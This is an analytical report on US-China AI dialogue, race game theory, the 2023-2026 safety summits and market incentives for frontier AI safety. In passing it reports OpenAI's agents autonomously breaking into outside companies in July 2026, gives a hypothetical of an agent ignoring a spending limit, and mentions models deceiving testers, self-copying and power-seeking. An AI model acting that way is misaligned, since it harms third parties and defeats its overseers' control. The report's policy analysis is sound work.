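An incident channel also needs officials who will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials who have met before know whom to ask for and are more likely to have permission to reply. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. These small exchanges would also test whether the 2026 incident channel works before anyone needs it urgently.

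### Words that can become rules

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government's account of the September 2026 summit included a broader version, that "AI must be kept under human control", and two months later Trump and Xi applied the idea to military decisions. None of this is binding, but anyone drafting a treaty on military AI can now start from words that both countries' leaders have accepted.

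Talks that begin with voluntary measures can eventually produce a binding treaty, as they did in the Cold War. Thirty-five countries agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to voluntarily give each other 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. At Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections on the ground. In 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that limited their tanks and artillery. The earlier agreements gave negotiators something to build on, but reaching the treaty took 15 years and a very different Soviet leader.

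*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reaches a similar view from role-playing exercises about AI races. The best chance of a good outcome came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and eventually signing agreements with rigorous verification. The players didn't face pressures such as having to win elections, so the results may not apply to real governments. The harder problem is that AI may develop too quickly to leave years for building trust.

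### What official and unofficial talks can each do

Only officials can commit a government, staff an alert line or tell a ministry to change its procedures. In China they also give others permission to take part. Chan argued that even a limited official dialogue matters because it provides a "green light from the top". But an official usually arrives with an agreed position and must explain any departure from it at home.

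In talks that bind nobody, scientists and former officials can admit that their own country's tests are poor, or try out a proposal that their government would disown if it went badly. The best-known example of such talks is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear weapons. According to Guest and colleagues, historians credit the conferences with contributing to the treaty that banned most nuclear tests and to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American and Chinese scientists have held similar meetings on AI, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) describes these meetings as a complement to official efforts.

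Some participants in unofficial talks are closer to their governments than others. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expected the same of Chinese participants in AI talks. Such people may be less free to speak, but what they hear is more likely to reach somebody with power. The guide also advises organisers to make sure participants know how little influence some of them have. Otherwise, if a company does the opposite of what its researcher said at the talks, the others may decide that the researcher lied.

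Ideally, the two kinds of talks support each other. For instance, scientists could work out which test results should count as a warning sign, and officials could then agree to report those results.

### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to restrain a dangerous line of AI development or race ahead with it, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

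| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B will show restraint. Restraint then earns A an average of 4*p*. Racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* is above two thirds.

If A puts the chance that B will restrain at 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so A races. If talks raise A's estimate to 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so A restrains. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and A changes its choice only because it now thinks B is more likely to restrain.

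Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma. Each country does best by doing whatever the other does, so the situation is stable if both show restraint or if neither does. Both are better off with mutual restraint, but each has to believe that the other will show it, and that the other believes the same of it. One reason to publish a joint statement after a meeting is that each government then knows the other has seen it.

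In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a problem with promises in a game with the same order of payoffs. Even if B intends to race, it would like A to restrain, because B then gets 3 instead of 2. B will therefore promise restraint whatever it plans to do, and A learns very little from the promise. To move A's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, B has to do something that a country planning to race would want to avoid, such as letting foreign scientists examine its safety tests or passing a law that slows its own companies. Talks can provide the occasion for such steps.

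Misplaced trust also leaves A worse off. If talks raise A's estimate to 0.7 while the true chance is still 0.5, A restrains and gets 2 on average, when racing would have got it 2.5.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. The expected value of racing is then 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, and that of restraint is still 4*p*. Restraint would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. No amount of reassurance helps, because even if A is certain that B will restrain, A gets 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both restrained.

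Verification and penalties can help by changing the payoffs. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a country that races while the other restrains, and the penalty is 4. The average reward for racing alone falls from 5 to 3, and the countries are back in the stag hunt. They still have to trust each other enough to restrain, so talks become useful again once the penalties exist. Countries may also use talks to agree on inspectors in the first place.

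Repetition could also deter cheating, if the cheating is discovered. Suppose the countries make this choice every year, and if either cheats, both race from then on. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first year (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every year after that (2 instead of 4). The later losses deter a patient government, but not one that expects to win so decisively that there will be no later rounds.

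### Which game the United States and China are in

American rhetoric suggests a prisoner's dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the government fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or surpasses people. China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

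The two governments have also kept their competition out of the talks. American officials left export controls on advanced chips out of their September proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). BigGo Finance reported that the United States then tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen summit.

Rendall and colleagues, however, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China can plan to lead in technology and still be cautious about the most dangerous kind. Its government warned in 2021 that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

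Several researchers argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because the winner may lose control of what it builds. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States waits. They treat Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. Leaving aside the benefits of success, building would then be worse than waiting if the American project had more than a 20% risk of losing control.

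In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also end up with a stag hunt after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation and deterrence would limit the dangers. Someone who doubts that cooperation would be so effective could keep the lower number and reach a different conclusion.

Roussel and colleagues calculate where the boundary lies. In their model a racing country gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. They measure the cost of that catastrophe, *C*, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. A country will match its rival's pause if

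*C* ≥ *W* × *q* × (1 − e^(−*B*)) / 0.15 − 1

where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *B* is the boost from racing. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1, *q* = 0.5), and with little uncertainty about the technology (*B* = 1.5), the formula gives about 1.6. Below that, both countries race whatever anyone says. A second formula in the paper gives about 8.9 as the point above which each would pause even if the other raced. Trust decides the outcome only in between.

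Leaders act on the harm they perceive, so the same two countries can be in a prisoner's dilemma under one president and a stag hunt under the next. Scientific evidence about loss of control could therefore change the game as well as reassure the two sides. Their payoffs would change if both governments came to think that losing control would be much worse than they had supposed.

It is less clear what effect China's catching up will have. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily. Roussel and colleagues say that racing is most tempting when countries are nearly level. In their formula, though, a country that is hopelessly behind needs a *C* of about 4.2 before it will match a pause, while an equal needs only 1.6. A mutual pause may therefore be easier for equals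 to keep.

This literature is less independent than it looks. Leonard Dung is an author of three of the papers, and two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The papers' models show that a trust dilemma is possible and how severe leaders would have to think a catastrophe would be, but they do not show what Trump or Xi thinks.

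The two countries' incentives to cooperate probably depend on the subject. Neither gains much from a misunderstood accident or a bad safety test, so talks can work there without penalties. On the speed of development, American policy in particular looks closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and talks alone are unlikely to slow anyone down.

### Dangers of dialogue, and how organisers can limit them

Scientists who discuss how to make AI safe may reveal how to make it more powerful. Guest and colleagues worried that such leaks could speed up progress and spread dangerous knowledge to more developers, and that fear of leaks could deter useful people from attending. They thought the added risk was small, because a researcher who wants to share an idea can already publish it, and one who wants to keep it secret will probably be careful around foreign rivals. Organisers can ban technical specifics,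 but Sheehan's proposed exchanges on testing would then be much less useful. American accusations that China steals AI technology, which Lim and Kok mention, make it harder to balance usefulness against the risk of leaks.

A less obvious danger is that participants come away excited about AI. Arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe also implies that it will be very powerful, and Guest and colleagues had repeatedly seen people respond by wanting their own side to build it faster. They advised facilitators to keep the conversation on accidents, which threaten everyone, and away from military uses.

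Talks can also serve as an excuse for delay, the complaint that Shenk tried to answer. The new chip restrictions show that talks have not stopped Washington from competing, but a safety law may be easier to postpone. One safeguard is to set goals that outsiders can check. Sheehan named two for the November talks: a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Legislators can also keep working on their own bills in the meantime, as California's did.

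A vague promise can make people think somebody has dealt with a problem. At Shenzhen the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase that does not by itself require any developer to do anything. If another government relaxes because of it, the harm is the same as that of misplaced trust in the game. Organisers can reduce this danger by publishing a summary of what participants still disagree about as well as what they agree on, and by not overstating what the talks are. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

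Colleagues at home can accuse participants in such talks of helping an adversary, as happened to some Pugwash scientists. Pugwash itself lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics considered biased towards communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommended non-partisan funding and neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland. They also favoured the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They thought this level of secrecy could do more harm than good in meetings between governments, where the public needs to know what its representatives said. Their advice is sensible but largely untested on AI, since it comes from a few past events, handbooks on resolving violent conflicts and their own experience.

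Finally, talks between two powers leave out nearly everyone who would suffer from a catastrophe, but keeping some meetings small has a practical advantage. Suppose a country will hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all its rivals will too. If it has one rival that is 90% likely to hold back, it will do the same. If it has four such rivals, deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9^4, or just under 66%, so the country races.

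This argument applies only to countries that could build frontier AI. It does not justify excluding others from discussions of testing or from incident warnings, where adding a participant does not make the rest less safe. Guest and colleagues wanted experts from other countries even in talks aimed mainly at the United States and China, partly because their presence makes the meeting feel less like a contest. But simply inviting the leading experts may leave the Chinese participants outnumbered, because the ten countries that produced the most AI research were the United States, China, India and seven clear American allies.

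## What the talks of 2023 to 2026 produced

International meetings nearly always end with a statement, so a statement is weak evidence that a meeting achieved anything. A better measure is what governments, companies or scientists did afterwards that they probably would not have done otherwise. By that measure, few of the talks on AI since 2023 achieved much, and the ones that did mostly produced evidence about AI and very little that limits it.

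### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

About 150 people attended the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It committed them to work together to understand the risks but to nothing more specific. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release.

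The participants also listed more ambitious ideas to discuss at later summits. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that governments should presume some models dangerous until they were shown to be safe, or should start testing models during training. Because the participants agreed to return to these ideas, the list is a fair standard for judging the summits that followed.

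At the Seoul summit of May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models and study their risks. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out when a model's risks become severe enough to require extra safeguards, and to prepare proposals for the next summit, in France. China attended but signed neither text. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made voluntary safety commitments. The institutes first met as a network that November, in San Francisco, and have since tested models together, for example to check whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages.

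Governments never produced the shared risk thresholds. France called its February 2025 meeting an "AI Action Summit" and gave much of the programme to jobs, energy use and AI for the public good. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. By June 2025 both countries had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, though both institutes went on testing models.

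More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the declaration of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It dealt largely with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and the initiatives it listed were voluntary. It required so little that the United States could support it without changing the position it had taken in Paris. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

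| Summit | Main text's signatories | Notable absences | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | A scientific report; a plan for governments to test models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | A network of safety institutes; company commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and bodies | United States, Britain | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
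| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | None among the leading AI powers | A declaration with voluntary initiatives |

Pressure to widen the subject of the talks existed from the start, so the later move away from safety was not simply a matter of the hosts losing interest. At Bletchley, participants already disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted governments to tackle existing harms, such as bias and AI-enabled crime, as energetically as future ones. They also discussed developing countries that lack the technology to build frontier AI but will feel its effects. A summit on access and skills bears more directly on such a country's economy than one on testing frontier models, which mostly concerns products made elsewhere.

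The wider agenda brought in more governments and left less time for the Bletchley list. No summit has adopted the idea that some models need proof of safety before release, or set common scientific standards for what counts as safe. Legislatures in Europe and America, not the summits, have given some voluntary commitments a legal basis.

### The scientists' report and the scientists' red lines

The most substantial product of Bletchley is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned from a group of experts under Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full report just before Paris, and the second just before New Delhi. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, but the experts write the text, which does not recommend particular policies.

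This limits how much the report can achieve, but also makes it easier for rival governments to use. An official who wants to discuss biological misuse can point to an assessment that neither Washington nor Beijing wrote. The report has also had a modest influence on lawmaking. California's governor asked a group of experts for advice before the state passed SB 53, and their report drew on Bengio's. But the group also used many other sources, and the state had been arguing about AI legislation for more than a year.

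Scientists have been bolder when speaking only for themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met at Ditchley Park in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing, scientists from China and the West proposed five "red lines" for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive its developers. In Venice, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

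The red lines are clearer than anything in the summit declarations, but they have no legal force, and nobody has the job of deciding when a system has crossed one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies on their own, which came at least close to crossing the line on cyberattacks. Whether they crossed it depends on how much damage counts as serious, and no institution could settle that. The scientists showed that experts from both sides could agree on a list of dangers, but agreeing was easier for them than for governments that might have to shut a system down.

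Some unofficial talks began before the summits. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman discusses his seven years in an American-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security. Conversations like these plausibly contributed to the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. But confidential talks leave little public evidence, so supporters and critics can rarely prove whether they had any influence.

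### The UN Dialogue in Geneva

The resolution that created the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance also set up a scientific panel. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments or companies, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. The UN General Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

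A week before the first Dialogue, the panel warned in a preliminary report that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so governments now receive two international assessments of AI from groups that he leads or helps to lead. Agreement between the two would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups.

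The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, put attendance at 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Even by the lower count, more than half of the UN's members attended, several times as many countries as at Bletchley.

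The organisers had spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics and campaigners, who sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and manage AI themselves. Most of the other groups put safety first. This difference probably explains much about the result. CADE's list of recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary includes the gap between rich and poor countries, investment in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children. It does not include dangerous capabilities in frontier models, although safe and secure AI was one of the four subjects on the programme.

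The co-chairs recorded "emerging areas of convergence" in their summary, but governments had not negotiated it, so its calls for more investment did not oblige anybody to pay. The summary also could not settle whether to limit what companies may build, the issue on which the United States and most other countries disagreed most. The participants clearly wanted to meet again. More than 500 of the submissions had asked for the process to continue, and the second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

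Some participants were dissatisfied. Immediately after the Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights and technology, and a law centre in Delhi gathered people from civil society, universities, industry and international organisations to discuss how it had gone. They wanted to know how the organisers had chosen the agenda and which submissions had shaped it. They asked for more than symbolic inclusion of affected communities and raised the shortage of money in the Global South. They also sought concrete commitments before the next meeting, including red lines and a principle that AI must remain controllable.

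These critics support the UN process and want more from it, which makes their complaint harder to dismiss than Washington's. A meeting of 163 countries can agree quickly on a broad theme, but the kind of commitments they want would require the negotiation that the resolution avoided. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", apparently a reference to the two-month conference in 1945 that founded the UN and produced its charter.

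### The United States and China, from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held government talks devoted to AI on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. Biden and Xi had agreed to them in California six months earlier. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two sides published separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

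The talks resumed only after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to try again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the next exchange on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names He and Bessent as the officials in charge.

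The AI talks have moved from diplomats to the officials who handle tariffs. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and have direct access to their presidents, which helps, but trade disputes could now disrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Beijing has cut off talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024, it suspended discussions on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

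Bessent proposed the incident channel at the New York meeting. According to Stanciuc, he said that greater transparency between the world's two leading AI powers was very important. In an interview described in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he said he wanted a common understanding of risks such as runaway agents and non-state actors.

Beijing had pressed hardest to reopen chip export controls, but the American side kept them off the agenda. Leaving them out probably made an agreement possible, since each country could accept a warning system without giving up anything in the competition over chips. It also meant that the talks did not address one of the main factors in how fast China can build frontier AI.

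Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal, but it accepted less than a week later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts from both governments, which are nearly identical except for what they call the technology. Both give November as the date of the next exchange.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government could therefore keep quiet about an embarrassing failure and later argue that it had not been serious enough to report. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the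 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This separate arrangement may also matter for AI, because an officer who sees a strange attack on a military network is likely to call another officer first.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, but it is unclear whether a separate round of AI talks took place that month. Xinhua's account of the meeting on 19 November, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), includes a sentence from Xi about AI but mentions neither a round of talks nor the incident channel. Bessent described the meeting to CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's report of the interview does not mention a round either.

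The Chinese commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, another product of the May summit, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government has announced a formal round of AI talks, though both would have had good reason to if one had taken place. Officials could have met quietly, but the November round should not be counted as an achievement until one of the governments confirms it.

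According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account. There is no published list of guardrails and no public sign that China believes it has accepted any. At most, the two presidents seem to have agreed in conversation that some limits would be desirable.

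The pledge to keep humans involved in major military decisions is clearer, but the evidence for it also comes mainly from the American side. Bessent called it one of the main achievements of the trip, while Xinhua reported only Xi's more general wish that AI always remain under human control. Bessent's account is believable because China had accepted a narrower version for nuclear weapons in 2024. Still, the pledge would be easier to abandon than one in a joint text, since only one side has announced it.

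The chip restrictions that Washington announced three days before the meeting also covered chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The summit still went ahead, and Xinhua's account of it is friendly. By the standards of recent years this is some progress, because the two countries kept talking about AI while openly competing over it. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could eventually give the incident channel the staff and procedures it lacks.

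### Opposite positions on global rules

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports both remarks and notes that Xi had argued in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai.

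Each position suits the country that holds it. American companies lead in frontier AI, so a global limit on the most capable models would restrict them first. China is behind and short of advanced chips, so it would gain from rules that slowed the leader, and from international bodies where many members share its dislike of American export controls. Calling for coordination in general terms also commits a country to fairly little. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions no limit that Chinese developers would have to observe.

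Both arguments are reasonable, even though they are self-interested. Trump worries that a global regulator could hold back useful technology, and Xi worries that neither country can manage the risks alone. Their positions are also closer than their speeches suggest. Trump said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, and Yang and Wang record him as asking for more cooperation on superintelligence. Both men can accept an arrangement between their governments that leaves each free to regulate its own companies.

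The incident channel asks governments to share information and does not restrict what companies may build. This helps explain why agreement on it was possible in September, when years of summits had made no progress on thresholds and red lines. For the same reason, agreement on the channel is poor evidence that limits on development will come next. Such limits would require Washington to accept the kind of international rule it has opposed in Paris, New Delhi, New York and Shenzhen.

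### Whether early talks paid

A list of good things that happened after 2023 is not enough to make the case for early talks, because some of them had other causes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. American companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, also before the summit. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a task force the government had created that spring, so it might well have existed without a summit, perhaps with less money and a lower profile.

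Other results probably would not have happened without the talks. The Bletchley participants agreed to support Bengio's report, and Britain commissioned it. The network of institutes came directly from the Seoul summit. Seven leading developers published their safety policies at the British government's request on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit opened. Anthropic had already published a safety framework that September, but the summit gave the other companies a deadline and an audience.

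The incident channel is the most important case and the hardest to judge. The agreement in Washington came 28 months after the first official meeting in Geneva, and very little seems to connect the two. The American administration had changed, different ministries were in charge, and the Chinese government restarted its numbering of the talks at one. If the early talks had worked by building relationships, there should be more continuity. Once both presidents wanted a result, their officials took four months to reach the first exchange and less than another week to agree on the channel.

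The July break-in by OpenAI's agents may also have helped. In a September interview, Bessent put runaway agents among the risks he wanted to discuss and blamed OpenAI's management for the attack. The incident seems at least to have made the need for a warning system easier to explain, much as the discovery of the ozone hole strengthened the case for limits on chemicals.

The main benefit of early talks comes in a crisis, as their defenders can point out, and none has yet tested the arrangement. That is a good reason not to dismiss the talks, but it also means that their supporters cannot yet claim success. The channel will have proved useful when one government uses it to report something embarrassing that the other did not already know. That requires named officials and an agreement on what to report. The presidents' next chance to provide both is in mid-December, when they expect to meet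 at the G20 summit in Miami.

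## How firms and markets could keep frontier AI safe

None of the international talks since 2023 has limited what a company may build, so the safety of a new frontier model still depends mainly on its developer. Defenders of self-governance argue that developers understand their models better than any official could and can change their rules in weeks, while a legislature may take years. They add that companies have reasons to use that knowledge well, because an unsafe product drives away customers, brings lawsuits and damages a company's reputation. The most disputed premise is that these consequences are serious enough to change a company's decision when safety is expensive.

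### Who makes the argument, and how far they take it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes furthest in arguing for leaving the market alone. He wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, in a passage Shenk quotes, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths that will otherwise happen. This argument also gives companies little reason to restrain themselves. Andreessen's manifesto even counts "risk management" among the slogans of a campaign against technology.

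In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, wants companies to be free to launch most AI products without permission, and regulators to step in only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". Regulators could act before anyone is hurt if a laboratory test counts as proof, but the rule would be useless against a pandemic if they had to wait for victims.

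Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, trusts the market less. In the essay that Frazier was reviewing, he called for a mix of voluntary action and laws that bind everyone, with the laws as light as possible and confined to cases where the market fails. For example, companies have no clear business reason to disclose how they train their models. By December 2026 he wanted legislation to go further and include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to a letter to a parliamentary committee from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland (White, 2026).

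Others see voluntary rules as a trial run for law, much as Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation a first step. It is easier for a legislature to copy a rule that several companies have tried than to invent one, and California roughly copied company practice when it made safety frameworks compulsory.

### Knowledge, speed and safety frameworks

Even critics of self-regulation accept that AI companies know more about their models than governments do. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that much of what an assessor needs to know about a model's training and testing is either a trade secret or know-how that staff have never written down. Governments also struggle to hire people who could interpret this information, because they pay less and manage more rigidly than companies.

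A safety framework is supposed to turn this knowledge into a rule. For each dangerous capability, the company decides in advance what test result would be alarming. A model that reaches this threshold needs extra safeguards before release, such as filters on its answers and tighter security against theft. Anthropic added such safeguards in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons.

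Companies can also respond to a surprise immediately, as Sam Altman did when he paused OpenAI's model training after the July break-in. But they can loosen their rules just as quickly. One of Anthropic's thresholds used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons. It now applies only to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic reported that its models may meet the old description but do not meet the new one. The new wording may well be a better measure of danger, but outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a company changes a threshold that its models may already have crossed.

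Anthropic did at least publish the change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he was sceptical of the company's regular risk reports until he read the one for August 2026, which revealed a good deal of unflattering information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He added that his new view assumes the company had not left out the worst of it.

### What customers can see

Customers push for safety when a dangerous fault also annoys them. Suppose a business lets an AI agent manage its accounts, and the agent ignores a spending limit to finish a task. The business will complain or switch to a rival, so the developer has a reason to train agents that respect limits. That training also makes agents less likely to ignore limits that matter to everyone else. This overlap is the strongest part of the market argument, because customers who pay for a reliable product are also paying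 for some protection against loss of control.

The overlap between what customers want and what safety requires does not extend to misuse. A business that uses a model to write software cannot tell from its work whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. It may not want the safeguards, since a filter strict enough to stop the stranger will sometimes refuse a legitimate biologist. Customers also learn from experience, so they are poorly placed to judge the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened before. Even the most careful customers will give good reviews to a model that behaves well in ordinary use and badly only in rare circumstances.

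Customers could rely on someone else's inspection, as airline passengers do. This requires an inspector who can see inside the company and is free to publish what they find.

### Courts and insurers

A person whom a product injures can sue its maker. In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the maker took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

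*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is what the precaution costs, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs $2 million and would lower the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by half a percentage point. It saves $5 million on average, so a company that leaves it out is careless and may have to pay if the attack happens. A company that expects this will install the filter.

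Safety frameworks could make such cases easier to win. In December 2025 METR updated a survey of what the companies' policies have in common, and a claimant could use such a survey to show that a developer omitted something its rivals do. A developer could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally lax. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few other tugs had them.

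A court cannot collect more than a company owns, however, and beyond that point a worse catastrophe costs the company nothing extra.

Insurance could help with smaller losses by making AI firms pay every year for a danger that may be remote. An insurer bases the premium on its estimate of how likely a client is to cause harm, so a safeguard that lowers the risk saves the client money each year, even if no accident happens.

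Reducing the risk of a catastrophe saves a developer little on insurance, because no prudent insurer promises to pay more than it can raise. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Cover for the whole loss would cost at least $10 million a year, and a safeguard that halved the risk would save $5 million of that. But according to Thomas, the entire pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. With that limit, the insurer's average yearly payout would be $50,000, and halving the risk would save the developer $25,000. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would therefore be worth buying with full cover but not with the capped policy, although it would prevent the same harm.

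Insurers also need data, which they lack for frontier AI. Thomas says cyber insurers failed for decades to make their clients safer, and have recently succeeded mainly by insisting on old precautions such as installing software updates and asking for a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could similarly require a developer to guard its models against theft and keep records of what its agents do. These measures would be useful, but they would not reveal whether a new model had learned to deceive its testers.

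### Investors, founders and staff

Investors can discipline a company by voting out its managers, selling their shares or refusing to provide more money. Large investment funds have an additional reason to care about a catastrophe, because it would damage thousands of other companies in which they own shares.

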